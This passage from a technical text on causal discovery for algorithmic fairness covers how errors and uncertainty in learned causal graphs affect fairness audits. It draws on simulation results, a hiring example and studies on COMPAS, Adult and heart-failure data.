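Given their assumptions, PC and GES both find the right equivalence class if the sample is large enough, but how large depends on the true model, which nobody knows. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each possible true model, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if some sample size makes that probability small for all models at once. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that causal discovery based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. When the time order is unknown, this is true even without hidden common causes.

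For its five-variable graph, the company concluded that education builds strength because distance and strength are independent among applicants with the same sex and education. But distance and strength could also be almost independent among these applicants in a second model, where strength affects education and distance affects both, if the two links between distance and strength nearly cancel. However many records the company has, the cancellation could be close enough that the two models would produce practically the same data. Yet a year of education adds 4 points of strength in the first model and none in the second.

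The theorem applies to any method, including score-based ones. It also rules out confidence intervals for such an effect that are valid under every model and also shrink to the true value as the sample grows.

This problem doesn't affect every question about fairness. Robins and colleagues note that uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments, where the association equals the causal effect. Likewise, if nothing causes both sex and the company's score, the total effect of sex is the raw gap in scores, which the company can estimate without knowing any other arrow in the graph. The problem does arise for interventional and path-specific fairness when they depend on the direction of the arrow between education and strength.

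One reply is that close cancellations must be rare. Robins and colleagues show that for a Bayesian who starts with a fixed, smooth prior, the troublesome models matter less and less as the data accumulate. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) rules out close cancellations by assuming "strong faithfulness", which requires every partial correlation to be larger than some fixed number λ unless the graph forces it to be zero. Under this assumption, PC is uniformly consistent.

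Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often the assumption fails in random graphs, with the strength of each arrow drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, it failed in nearly all cases with λ = 0.1, about 90% with λ = 0.01 and about 70% with λ = 0.001. With 10,000 records, a test at the 1% level would detect a partial correlation of 0.01 only 6% of the time. Detecting one of 0.001 with 97% probability would take about 20 million records.

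When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak arrows, far fewer trees violated the assumption, because a tree has only one path between any two variables. Excluding them made little difference in dense graphs, where strong effects along different paths can still cancel.

These percentages overstate the danger to a fairness audit. A graph counts as a failure if even one of its many partial correlations is too small, but the resulting error may concern something that does not affect the verdict, such as the link between housing costs and distance. The percentages also assume a uniform distribution of arrow strengths, which was chosen for convenience. But the results undermine the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations have probability zero, because near-cancellations are just as harmful in a limited sample. Background knowledge is more helpful. Uhler and colleagues point out that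 if the order of the variables is known, finding the graph only requires testing whether each arrow's strength is zero, and the problem with cancellations disappears.

Another option is to let the method abstain, though the company will then get fewer answers. Zhang and Spirtes describe a modified algorithm that returns "no conclusion" when a correlation it relies on is too small. This algorithm is uniformly consistent under a weaker assumption. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) weakens the assumptions further.

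### How accurate the methods are in tests

To measure accuracy, researchers usually simulate data from a graph they know. *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score* (2023) did this for networks in which a few variables have many connections. When variables had four neighbours on average, the results were:

| Method | True edges found | Reported edges that were true | True arrowheads found | Reported arrowheads that were true |
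|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 83% | 99% | 77% | 97% |
| fGES (a fast version of GES) | 71% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| PC | 67% | 100% | 31% | 52% |
| DAGMA (continuous optimisation) | 63% | 100% | 48% | 92% |

Almost every edge PC found was real, but it missed a third of the true edges, and about half of its arrowheads were wrong. This is consistent with missing edges leading to wrong colliders. BOSS did much better but still missed about one in six true edges.

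Learning the graph may be harder from real data than from simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that in typical simulations a variable's variance tends to increase along the causal order, because each variable adds its own noise to the variation it gets from its causes. Some continuous-optimisation methods benefit from this pattern, and a simple baseline that exploits it did equally well. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled all variables to the same variance, those optimisation methods failed to find the true graph or even its equivalence class.

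Outside simulations, variance often depends on the choice of units. Among the company's male applicants, strength varies more than education measured in years, so sorting by variance would correctly put education first. If the company recorded education in days, it would put strength first. The results of partial correlation tests do not depend on the units, so this criticism does not apply to PC.

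Simulations can also favor PC through their choice of arrow weights. Kalisch and Bühlmann drew every weight between 0.1 and 1, which excluded very weak arrows and negative ones. Without negative arrows, a direct effect and an indirect effect could never cancel as they do for sex and strength.

In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) used simulated datasets of 5,000 records to measure how unfair models are when they rely on estimated graphs. Two existing methods estimated a CPDAG and then trained a model to be interventionally fair. Chikahara's own method groups variables into clusters, which requires fewer independence tests. Chikahara measured unfairness as the distance between the distributions of predictions under different values of the sensitive attributes. In the linear datasets with 15 variables, average unfairness was 0.069 for both existing methods and 0.060 for Chikahara's.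 With 45 variables, it was 0.040 and 0.052 for the existing methods and 0.020 for Chikahara's. A model that used the true graph had zero unfairness throughout.

Chikahara attributes the larger gap at 45 variables to unreliable CPDAGs. This explanation is plausible because more variables require more tests, but the results varied so much between datasets that they are only weak evidence for it.

### When missing evidence looks like fairness

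Kalisch and Bühlmann argue that one cannot recover the whole graph from little data, so it is better to find a few reliable edges. In their simulations, 91% of the edges that PC reported were correct, a much higher share than for the score-based methods they tried. Preferring a few reliable edges makes sense for a biologist choosing which genes to study next. A fairness auditor should instead prefer to miss fewer true edges, even if more of the reported edges are false, because a false arrow from sex to education may lead the company to give up a useful feature, while a missing true arrow may lead it to use education in the belief that sex has no influence on it.

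In the example with a gap of a fifth of a year, the test fails to find the edge at least 63% of the time with 500 records, and the graph then shows A → S ← E. Education is a non-descendant of sex in every member of that graph's equivalence class, so by Kusner and colleagues' lemma, any score based on education is counterfactually fair. But the company knows only that it had too few records to detect the gap.

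The influences that tests miss are mostly weak, but their effects can add up even if each does little harm alone. Suppose that the company has ten features like education, that women average a fifth of a standard deviation below men on each, and that the features are otherwise unrelated. With 500 records, the tests will wrongly classify about six of them as independent of sex. On a score that adds up those six, women will average half a standard deviation below men. If the company hires the top 10% of applicants by this score, it will take about 14% of the men and 6% of the women.

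The company can guard against this by also testing the finished score against sex. If the gap is half a standard deviation, 500 records are almost always enough to detect it. But this test measures only the total effect, so if the company considers some of the influence legitimate, it still needs the graph to separate the fair part from the unfair part.

The fewer people a group has in the data, the more likely the method is to miss the effect of belonging to it. If only 5% of applicants belong to the group that is behind, the same gap of a fifth of a standard deviation corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.04. The test finds the edge about 5% of the time with 500 records and 26% with 2,000.

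This also gives companies a bad incentive, because they can make a model look fairer by collecting less data or by choosing a stricter significance level, which normally counts as careful statistics. An auditor could instead collect more data or choose a looser level. At a level of 20% instead of 1%, the test detects the partial correlation of 0.1 in 83% of samples of 500. But up to a fifth of the features that sex does not influence will then appear to be influenced by it, and the extra edges can make other edges point the wrong way.

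It would be better to treat a feature as unaffected only when the data rule out any influence large enough to matter. That can take thousands of records. If the company has 500 records and the sample partial correlation, with one variable held fixed, is exactly zero, the 99% confidence interval still runs from −0.115 to 0.115. To narrow the interval to ±0.05, the company would need about 2,650 records.

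## How a wrong or undecided edge changes the measured unfairness

A learned graph can lack a true arrow, contain a false one, or have one backwards. An undirected edge in a CPDAG leaves the arrow's direction undecided. How much an error changes the measured unfairness depends on where the edge is and which kind of unfairness the company measures, and some errors do not change it.

The construction company again has unlimited records, so any errors come from the graph and not the data. Half of its applicants are women. As before, women have one year less education and are 10 points weaker than men with the same education, and each year of education adds 4 points of strength. The score is Ŷ = S + 5E − 3A. The company fits equations to the graph it assumes and uses them to calculate three effects of being a woman on the score: the total effect, the effect with strength held fixed (the interventional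 unfairness), and the effect along the paths the critics consider unfair, which are the direct arrow and every path that starts with the arrow from sex to education.

| Error in the graph | Descendants of sex | Total effect | Strength held fixed | Critics' unfair paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | education, strength | −22 | −8 | −12 |
| Sex → education missing | strength | −13 | −3 | −3 |
| Sex → strength missing | education, strength | −14 | −8 | −14 |
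| Education → strength missing | education, strength | −22 | −8 | −8 |
| Sex → distance added | education, strength, distance | −22 | −8 | −12 |
| Sex → education reversed | strength | −13 | −3 | −3 |
| Education → strength reversed | education, strength | −22 | +6 | +6 |

### Missing arrows

If the graph lacks the arrow from sex to education, education is no longer a descendant of sex. When the company changes a woman's sex in the fitted equations, her education then stays the same. The calculation leaves out the 5 points she loses directly from her education and the 4 she loses from its effect on strength, so the company gets a total effect of −13 instead of −22.

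A missing arrow usually makes a model look fairer, but it can also make it look less fair. If women had one year more education than men, the true total effect would be −4, because the extra education would offset most of the effect of the other paths. The graph without the arrow would still give −13. Leaving out an arrow deletes every path that runs through it, so the estimated unfairness is too low when the deleted paths harm the same group as the remaining paths, and too high when they offset the remaining paths. Valério and colleagues found an underestimate of this kind in a simulation. When they forbade their algorithm to draw an arrow from the sensitive attribute to one of the features, the estimated share of rejected people who would have been accepted with a different value of the attribute fell.

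When an arrow is left out, the estimated effects of the remaining arrows can also include part of its effect. Without the arrow from sex to strength, the company predicts strength from education alone. Women have less of both, so the fitted line is too steep, at 6 points per year instead of 4. The estimated total effect is too small, but the part the critics call unfair is too large, at 14 points instead of 12.

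The company can catch some of these errors by checking the total effect. Nothing causes sex, so the total effect must equal the raw gap of 22 points. If the equations give 13 or 14, an arrow is missing. This check won't catch a missing arrow from education to strength. The total is still right without that arrow, but 4 points move from the unfair paths to the fair one.

When an attribute has causes, a missing arrow can also remove a variable from the adjustment set. In the school example by Makhlouf and colleagues, an analyst who overlooked the arrow from neighbourhood to weak classes would not adjust for neighbourhood and would mistake the equal firing rates for fairness.

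In every row of the table, the company knows the direct effect of −3, because it can read it off its own formula. An auditor who has only the managers' past scores has to learn the arrows into the score too. Suppose that those scores follow the same formula, but the auditor's graph has no arrow from education to the score. Among applicants of equal strength, women have 1.8 years more education than men, and the auditor's equation credits this to their sex:

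Ŷ = constant + 2S + 6A

The total effect is still −22, but the direct effect has changed from −3 to +6, and the indirect effect from −19 to −28. A formula that marks women down now appears to favour them. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) proves that, for a sensitive attribute without causes, the indirect effect equals the total effect plus the direct effect of the opposite change. So when the total effect is right, any error in the direct effect reappears in the indirect effect with the opposite sign.

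### Extra arrows

A false arrow does not make the estimated effects wrong if the company has enough data. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, prove that a graph gives the right effect of every variable on every other, for all distributions the true graph allows, exactly when it contains all the true arrows, no matter how many others it contains. For example, the company would estimate a strength of zero for a false arrow from sex to distance, because men and women live equally far from the college on average.

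A designer who uses only non-descendants will still drop a harmless feature because of the false arrow. With limited data, the arrow also misleads the auditor. Among 500 applicants, the averages of men and women on an unrelated feature will differ by chance, with a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so an auditor who reports the size of the effect without its sign will find some unfairness where there is none.

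Someone who knows the order of the variables but not the arrows can draw every arrow that the order allows. The result contains every arrow in the true graph, so the effects are right, although estimating them takes more records. This works only if the order is right, because a wrong order can reverse an arrow and leave out the true one.

### Reversed arrows

Peters and Bühlmann motivate their Structural Intervention Distance with an example in which two estimated graphs of five variables each differ from the truth by one edge. The graph with an extra arrow gets all 20 effects right, while the one with a reversed arrow can get eight wrong, the most that one wrong edge can cause in a graph of that size. Discovery algorithms are usually scored by counting wrong edges, which gives both graphs the same score. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) also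 takes into account how far apart the true and estimated distributions are. Both distances are based on setting one variable at a time, so an auditor can't use either to tell whether a graph is good enough for interventional fairness, which involves setting the sensitive attribute and the admissible variables together.

When the reversed arrow touches the sensitive attribute, a mediator becomes a confounder, a common cause of the attribute and the decision. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, write out the consequences for a decision Y and one other variable C. If A causes C, the total effect is the raw gap:

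P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

If C causes A, the analyst has to adjust for C:

Σ꜀ [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] P(c)

The second graph has no indirect effect, because no path leads from A through C to the decision. If the company treated education as a cause of sex, it would compare men and women with equal education and get −13. This is the same number as when the arrow was missing, but checking it against the raw gap no longer helps, because the company would now attribute the other 9 points to confounding.

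Some analysts adjust for other variables as a precaution. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) does this for gender and race but concedes that it may be unnecessary, because other covariates are unlikely to cause either. Adjusting can also be harmful, since adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that runs through it. An analyst who instead mistakes a confounder for a mediator will count differences that the sensitive attribute did not cause as part of its effect.

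If the reversed arrow connects two direct effects of sex, such as education and strength, both remain descendants of sex and the total effect stays at −22. But with strength held fixed, the measured effect changes from −8 to +6. The company now believes that strength affects education, so it compares the education of equally strong men and women, and the women have more.

### Two graphs that fit the same data

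The simplest case needs only two features. Let nothing cause A, let X₁ be admissible, and let all noise be normal. In the first graph, X₁ affects X₂, and both noise terms have a variance of 1:

X₁ = A + U₁

X₂ = 0.5A + X₁ + U₂

In the second graph, X₂ affects X₁, and the noise terms W₂ and W₁ have variances of 2 and 0.5:

X₂ = 1.5A + W₂

X₁ = 0.25A + 0.5X₂ + W₁

Both graphs imply the same distribution. Raising A by 1 raises the average of X₁ by 1 and the average of X₂ by 1.5. Among people with the same A, X₁ has variance 1, X₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. These numbers determine the whole distribution, so no independence test or score can distinguish the graphs.

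Now suppose we use the predictor X₂ − 0.5A and set X₁ to x for everyone. Under the first graph, X₂ becomes 0.5A + x + U₂, so the A terms cancel and the prediction is x + U₂. This does not depend on A, so the unfairness is 0. Under the second graph, setting X₁ does not affect X₂, because X₂ comes before X₁. The prediction is 1.5A + W₂ − 0.5A = A + W₂, and the unfairness is 1.

An auditor who regresses X₂ on A and X₁ finds a coefficient of 0.5 on A whichever graph is true. This is correct under the first graph, but under the second the true value is 1.5. In the second graph, X₁ is a common effect of A and W₂, so among people with the same X₁, W₂ is lower by exactly 1 for each additional unit of A, which lowers the coefficient by 1.

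The only linear predictors that pass under both graphs are those that use X₁ alone. For a predictor αA + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, raising A by 1 with X₁ held fixed changes the prediction by α + 0.5β₂ under the first graph and by α + 1.5β₂ under the second. Both changes are zero only if α and β₂ are zero. A company that wants to keep X₂ with a weight of 1 can minimize the size of the worst-case change by choosing α = −1, which gives −0.5 under the first graph and +0.5 under the second.

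The total effect of A on the same predictor is α + β₁ + 1.5β₂ under both graphs, so A has a total effect of 1 on X₂ − 0.5A. The graphs differ in whether that effect passes through the admissible feature, which would make it permissible, or bypasses that feature.

### When the direction makes no difference

The agreement about the total effect extends to counterfactuals for individual people, provided that the equations are linear and nothing causes A or shares a hidden cause with it. Collect all the other variables in a vector X and write the equations as

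X = c + bA + BX + N

Here b contains the strengths of the arrows from A, B those of the arrows among the other variables, and N the noise, which averages zero. The graph has no cycles, so one can always solve for X:

X = k + tA + R, where k = (I − B)⁻¹c, t = (I − B)⁻¹b and R = (I − B)⁻¹N

The noise N is independent of A, because A has no causes and shares no hidden causes with the other variables. R is therefore independent of A too, and the average of X among people with A = a is k + ta. So t is the gap between the group averages, which the company can calculate without a graph. Reversing an arrow changes b and B, but any two graphs that fit the same data must give the same t.

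The counterfactual depends on nothing else. Abduction gives R = X − k − tA. Replacing a with a′ and running the equations forward then gives

X(a′) = X + t(a′ − a)

At the company, women average one year less education and 14 points less strength than men. Adding these differences to the values for the woman with three years of education and a strength of 50 gives a male counterpart with four years and a strength of 64. The three-step calculation with education first gave the same counterpart, and the result is also the same with strength first.

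The result also holds for nonlinear predictors, because any predictor can compute a score once the features are known. The noise need not be normal, and the other variables can even have hidden common causes, because the derivation only needs the noise to be independent of A. An auditor of counterfactual fairness can therefore ignore every undecided edge between education, strength and the other variables.

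### Where this breaks down

It fails for admissible attributes because holding strength fixed replaces the equation for strength with a constant. The effect on the other variables then depends on whether they come before or after strength, and t does not contain that information. It fails for a similar reason for path-specific effects, which change A in some equations but not in others. Both cases require b and B separately.

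With nonlinear equations, it fails even for plain counterfactuals. Suppose men average three years of education and a strength of 62, and women average two years and 48. Within each sex, both features are normally distributed, with standard deviations of one year and 5 points. Education and strength are unrelated among men but have a correlation of 0.6 among women, perhaps because the courses that women take involve more heavy work. One woman has three years of education and a strength of 53, both one standard deviation above the female average. Assume that her noise, measured in standard deviations, would have been the same if she had been a man.

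- If education affects strength, her education predicts a strength of 51. The other 2 points are half a standard deviation of the noise, which has a standard deviation of 4 points among women. Among men education has no effect and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so as a man she would have had 62 + 2.5 = 64.5.
- If strength affects education, her strength is simply one standard deviation above average, and as a man she would have had 67.

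She loses 11.5 points for being a woman under one graph and 14 under the other. The choice of graph can also determine whether a predictor is fair. Suppose the company scores applicants by how far their strength is above the average for their sex. This is counterfactually fair if strength comes before education in the graph, but if education comes first, it is unfair, because she scores 5 as a woman and would have scored 2.5 as a man.

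The total effect is the same in both graphs, a 14-point loss of strength averaged over all women. Wu and colleagues prove that one can compute the total effect by conditioning on the sensitive attribute when that attribute has no causes and the score has no effects on other variables. Their proof does not require linear equations.

An auditor can partly test whether the linear case applies. If it does, R has the same distribution in both groups, so men and women have the same spreads and correlations and differ only in their averages. A correlation of 0 in one group and 0.6 in the other would show that the linear case does not apply. Matching spreads and correlations would not prove that it does, since different equations can produce the same data.

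### Learned graphs on real data

Binkytė and colleagues tested how much these differences matter on datasets that fairness researchers use. They ran PC, GES, FCI (a variant of PC that allows for hidden common causes), DirectLiNGAM (a linear non-Gaussian method), and SBCN, which draws an arrow when one event comes before another and makes it more likely. The only background knowledge they supplied was a rough time order in tiers. Where an algorithm left edges undirected, they tried every direction that added no new v-structure and reported the range of results.

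The first experiment used six simulated variables, 100,000 records and normal noise. PC, FCI and GES all recovered the correct equivalence class, with four directed and three undirected edges. DirectLiNGAM got the graph wrong, as expected with normal noise, but got it right with uniform noise.

The first real dataset was COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The variables were race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person committed another violent crime within two years. The second was Adult, with 32,561 people and seven variables, where the outcome is an income above $50,000. DirectLiNGAM cannot handle the mixture of categories and numbers in either. Binkytė and colleagues treated prior offences and education as legitimate mediators, and age, sex and marital status as illegitimate ones. In their results, positive numbers mean discrimination against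 non-white defendants or against women:

| Effect | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, total effect of race | 0.050 (FCI) | 0.125 (PC and GES) |
| COMPAS, through illegitimate mediators | −0.064 (PC) | 0.096 (PC) |
| Adult, total effect of sex | 0.157 (GES) | 0.196 (GES) |
| Adult, through illegitimate mediators | −0.003 (PC and FCI) | 0.184 (PC and FCI) |
| Adult, through education | −0.027 (GES) | 0.132 (PC and FCI) |

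The algorithms also gave different results for direct discrimination. PC and FCI produced an arrow from race to reoffending on COMPAS, but GES and SBCN did not. On Adult, only SBCN produced an arrow from sex to income.

On COMPAS, reversing the edge between race and age in the same PC output changes the measured unfairness from 0.096 to −0.064. When the edge runs from race to age, age is a mediator and the indirect effect counts against non-white defendants, but when it runs from age to race, the indirect effect counts in their favour.

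But age does not cause race, and the algorithms could draw that arrow only because Binkytė and colleagues had put race, sex and age in the same tier. If we add the rule that nothing causes the sensitive attribute, the PC graph for COMPAS gives a single indirect effect, 0.096, and the total effect equals the raw gap of 0.125 whatever the graph. On Adult, the same rule reduces the PC and FCI range for illegitimate mediators to one value, 0.184. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that causal discovery for fairness needs expert knowledge and that experts may disagree, but few would dispute this rule.

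The rule does not make the remaining numbers right. Race does not cause age either, so the association between them probably reflects who ends up in the data. It is doubtful that a path from race through age should count as discrimination. The outcomes, reoffending and income, are also not decisions by an algorithm or an employer, so the "direct discrimination" in these graphs includes every influence of race or sex that the few other variables leave out.

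The study therefore gives good evidence that the split into direct, legitimate and illegitimate effects depends on the algorithm. Sampling error is too small to explain the ranges on Adult, where it is below one percentage point for a simple difference between two large groups. The evidence that the total effect is uncertain is much weaker, because it relies on arrows that common sense rules out.

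### Other studies

Researchers have learned graphs from Adult several times, and their results differ even when they use the same algorithm. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) used PC with the same software and significance level as Binkytė and colleagues, and found a direct path from sex to income. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, GES and FCI on a larger set of variables that also included race and relationship status:

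| Study | PC | GES | FCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* | direct arrow | not used | not used |
| Binkytė and colleagues | none | none | none |
| Zanna and colleagues | direct arrow | direct arrow | unresolved |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The 2016 study put the direct effect at 0.025, below its 0.05 threshold for discrimination, so it reached the same verdict as it would have without the arrow. Its indirect effect through marital status was 0.175, close to the 0.184 that remains in the later study once its graph has no arrows into sex. Zanna and colleagues give no effect sizes, so we cannot tell from their comparison whether the arrows they found matter. Their GES graph has no directed path from race to salary, and they insist that an auditor should report this as "no pathway identified under this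 specification", a weaker claim than that race has no effect.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs found by algorithms with an expert's graph, using records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. The expert had connected 27 pairs of variables. PC and FCI each found seven of these pairs, GES found six, and ICA-LiNGAM, another linear non-Gaussian method, found ten. Replacing the expert's graph with the FCI graph changed the estimated direct effect of gender from −6.9% to +3.2% and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%.

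Those sign changes are weak evidence. Under the expert's graph, both direct effects had standard deviations above 39%, so Nagesh and colleagues could not distinguish either from zero. The expert's graph is also a doubtful benchmark, since it came from one person and contains cycles, which none of the algorithms can reproduce. The change in the mediators is a firmer finding. Under the FCI graph, every mediator except ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) was reclassified as a confounder. Blood pressure and kidney function cannot cause a patient's gender, so here too a simple rule about the sensitive attribute would have prevented part of the error.

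The true amount of discrimination was unknown in these studies. Wu and colleagues knew it in theirs because they made the rankings themselves. They ranked 1,000 German loan applicants by a sum of eight attributes, once with age, the sensitive attribute, and once without it. They then learned a graph with PC and measured direct discrimination relative to the average score of the favoured group. The result was 0.231 when the ranking used age and 0.026 when it did not, so a threshold of 0.05 gave the right verdict both times. But the second figure should have been exactly zero, and a threshold of 0.02 would have wrongly flagged the ranking that did not use age. A learned graph can thus be good enough to detect a large direct effect. However, every attribute had equal weight in the sum, which makes the arrows into the score easier to find than in decisions where some influences are weak.

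## Counterfactual fairness when the descendants of the sensitive attribute are uncertain

A score is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute. When part of the causal graph is uncertain, a feature may be a descendant in one candidate graph but not in another. In 2022, Zuo and colleagues showed how to identify which features are descendants in all, some or none of the candidate graphs without listing the graphs. They also measured how much accuracy a designer loses by using only the features that are descendants in none of them.

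### Definite and possible descendants

Sex is too easy an example here, because nothing the construction company records can cause it. Suppose instead that the company wants to treat applicants with a back injury fairly. It also records each applicant's years of heavy work, weekly hours of exercise, grip strength and hand size. Heavy work, exercise and hand size all affect grip strength. The CPDAG has undirected edges between the injury and heavy work and between the injury and exercise. Heavy work and exercise can injure people, but injured people may also avoid them. The graph has no other edges.

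The two undirected edges could point in four ways. If heavy work and exercise both caused the injury, they would form a v-structure that the data exclude. That leaves three graphs:

- injury → heavy work and injury → exercise
- heavy work → injury → exercise
- exercise → injury → heavy work

Zuo and colleagues call a feature a definite descendant if it descends from the sensitive attribute in every candidate graph, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none, and a possible descendant otherwise. Heavy work and exercise are possible descendants, and hand size is a definite non-descendant. In each graph, the injury affects heavy work or exercise, and both affect grip strength, so grip strength is a definite descendant even though neither path exists in all three graphs.

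There can be millions of candidate graphs, too many to check one by one, so the test by Zuo and colleagues works directly on the CPDAG or MPDAG. It uses a "critical set", which for a sensitive attribute A and a feature T contains the neighbours of A that come right after A on at least one chordless, possibly causal path from A to T. A path is chordless if only consecutive variables on it share an edge. It is possibly causal if no arrow between any two variables on it points from the later one to the earlier one. This definition avoids the mistake shown in the example by Perković and colleagues, where a path looked as if it could be causal but an arrow elsewhere in the graph had already ruled that out.

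Their Theorem 4.5 then classifies T:

1. If the critical set is empty, T is a definite non-descendant.
2. If A has an arrow into the critical set, or two members of the set are not adjacent, T is a definite descendant.
3. Otherwise, T is a possible descendant.

| Feature | Critical set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand size | empty | definite non-descendant |
| Heavy work | heavy work | possible descendant |
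| Exercise | exercise | possible descendant |
| Grip strength | heavy work and exercise, not adjacent | definite descendant |

The theorem works because, if the first edge of a chordless path points away from A, Meek's rule R1 forces each later edge to point onwards. Reversing one would create a v-structure. So T is a descendant exactly when A causes at least one member of the critical set. The members can all be causes of A only if every two of them are adjacent. If heavy work left people less time for exercise, those two would be adjacent, both could cause the injury, and grip strength would be only a possible descendant.

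### Strict and relaxed selection

Zuo and colleagues compare a strict method, which uses only definite non-descendants, with a relaxed one that also uses possible descendants to gain accuracy. In the back injury example, the strict method uses only hand size, while the relaxed method adds heavy work and exercise. The injury affects at least one of the two added features in all three candidate graphs, so either could be safe, but not both. A score based on hand size and heavy work would be fair in one of the graphs. A designer who relaxes the rule should therefore check whether all the chosen features are safe together in at least one candidate graph.

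The experiments used linear data from random graphs, with 100 graphs of each size and 1,000 records per graph. Both methods received the true CPDAG and the directions of some undecided edges. Unfairness is the average absolute difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for the same person with another value of the sensitive attribute. Error is the root mean squared error of the predictions.

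| Features used | Unfairness (10 variables) | Error (10 variables) | Unfairness (40 variables) | Error (40 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
| All except the sensitive attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Strict | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

Most of the lost accuracy would remain even if the graph were known. With 10 variables, excluding the true descendants raises the error by 0.444, and the undecided edges add another 0.072. The relaxed method's unfairness averages 0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.123, so it must be close to zero for most graphs and large for a few, and a designer cannot know which kind of graph they have.

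In a separate test on 10 variables, the relaxed method's unfairness fell from 0.075 to 0.018 when Zuo and colleagues revealed 60% of the undecided directions instead of 10%.

The strict method's guarantee no longer holds when the CPDAG is learned from data. With a CPDAG learned by GES, the strict method's unfairness was 0.079 with 10 variables and 0.024 with 40, compared with 0.084 and 0.038 for the relaxed method. The two methods differed little in the smaller graphs because both models include any descendant misclassified in the learned graph as a definite non-descendant. With 10 variables, both were still much fairer than the model that only left out the sensitive attribute, which had an unfairness of 0.203.

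Zuo and colleagues also predicted the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. In the graph that GES learned, sex influenced only study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving out these four features raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51. The reported unfairness was zero, but they calculated it with a graph drawn from the learned class. With so few records and the usual BIC penalty, GES tends to miss differences between male and female students smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, so some of the features that it found to be unaffected by sex may well depend on it.

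### When nothing causes the sensitive attribute

Zuo and colleagues prove that if the sensitive attribute has no causes, it has no possible descendants. All of the attribute's edges point away from it, and R1 orients the rest of each chordless path the same way. Each feature is therefore a descendant in all candidate graphs or in none, even if many other edges are undecided.

If the attribute also shares no hidden causes with the features, the designer does not need a graph to find its descendants. Any open path from sex to a feature starts with an arrow pointing away from sex and contains no collider, so all its arrows point toward the feature. Given faithfulness, the descendants of sex are therefore exactly the features that depend on sex in the data. The designer needs only one independence test per feature, and unlike in PC, an error in one test does not affect the others.

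Testing features one at a time can miss differences between groups in how the features relate to each other. Suppose that education and strength are normally distributed with the same averages and spreads for men and women, but are unrelated among men and have a correlation of 0.6 among women. Each feature alone is independent of sex. But if the company standardises both and adds them, 4.7% of women and 1.7% of men score above 3. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases, but they are another reason to test the finished score too.

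The assumption that an attribute has no causes should rest on facts about the attribute. Zuo and colleagues partly defend it with a remark by Kusner and colleagues that one should typically expect the causes of a sensitive attribute to be sensitive too. If place of origin affects religion, both would count as sensitive. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who worked on the original paper with Kusner, replies that counterfactual fairness never required this. A designer may treat religion as sensitive and still use place of origin as an ordinary feature. But religion then has a cause among the features, and some other features may again be only possible descendants of religion.

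### The dispute over demographic parity

If a set of features is independent of sex, any score built from them satisfies demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) went further and argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are practically equivalent.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the sensitive attribute is independent of the noise terms. If a score is counterfactually fair, women would have had the same distribution of scores had they been men. Because sex is independent of the noise, actual men also have that distribution. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for an admissions model without confounding. When this independence holds, an auditor can therefore reject a claim of counterfactual fairness without a graph, by showing that men and women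 have different score distributions.

Rosenblatt and Witter's argument in the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness, is weaker. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as a hidden background variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable. Changing someone's sex does not change the variable, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. But this is true only in a causal model they built for the purpose, and they acknowledge that they can choose the model.

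Silva objects that calling a number a latent variable does not make it a cause, and gives a counterexample that applies to the company. Suppose the company scores applicants by how many standard deviations their strength is above the average for their sex. If strength is normally distributed within each sex, men and women have the same distribution of scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the strength people would have as women and the strength they would have as men. For a woman who scores 1, the score she would have had as a man averages ρ, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). It is certain to be 1 only if ρ = 1. We never observe the same person as both a woman and a man, so no data, even from an experiment, can determine ρ.

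Silva acknowledges that the criteria coincide under strong assumptions. One example is a linear equation whose single noise term stays the same when the person's sex changes, which amounts to assuming that ρ = 1.

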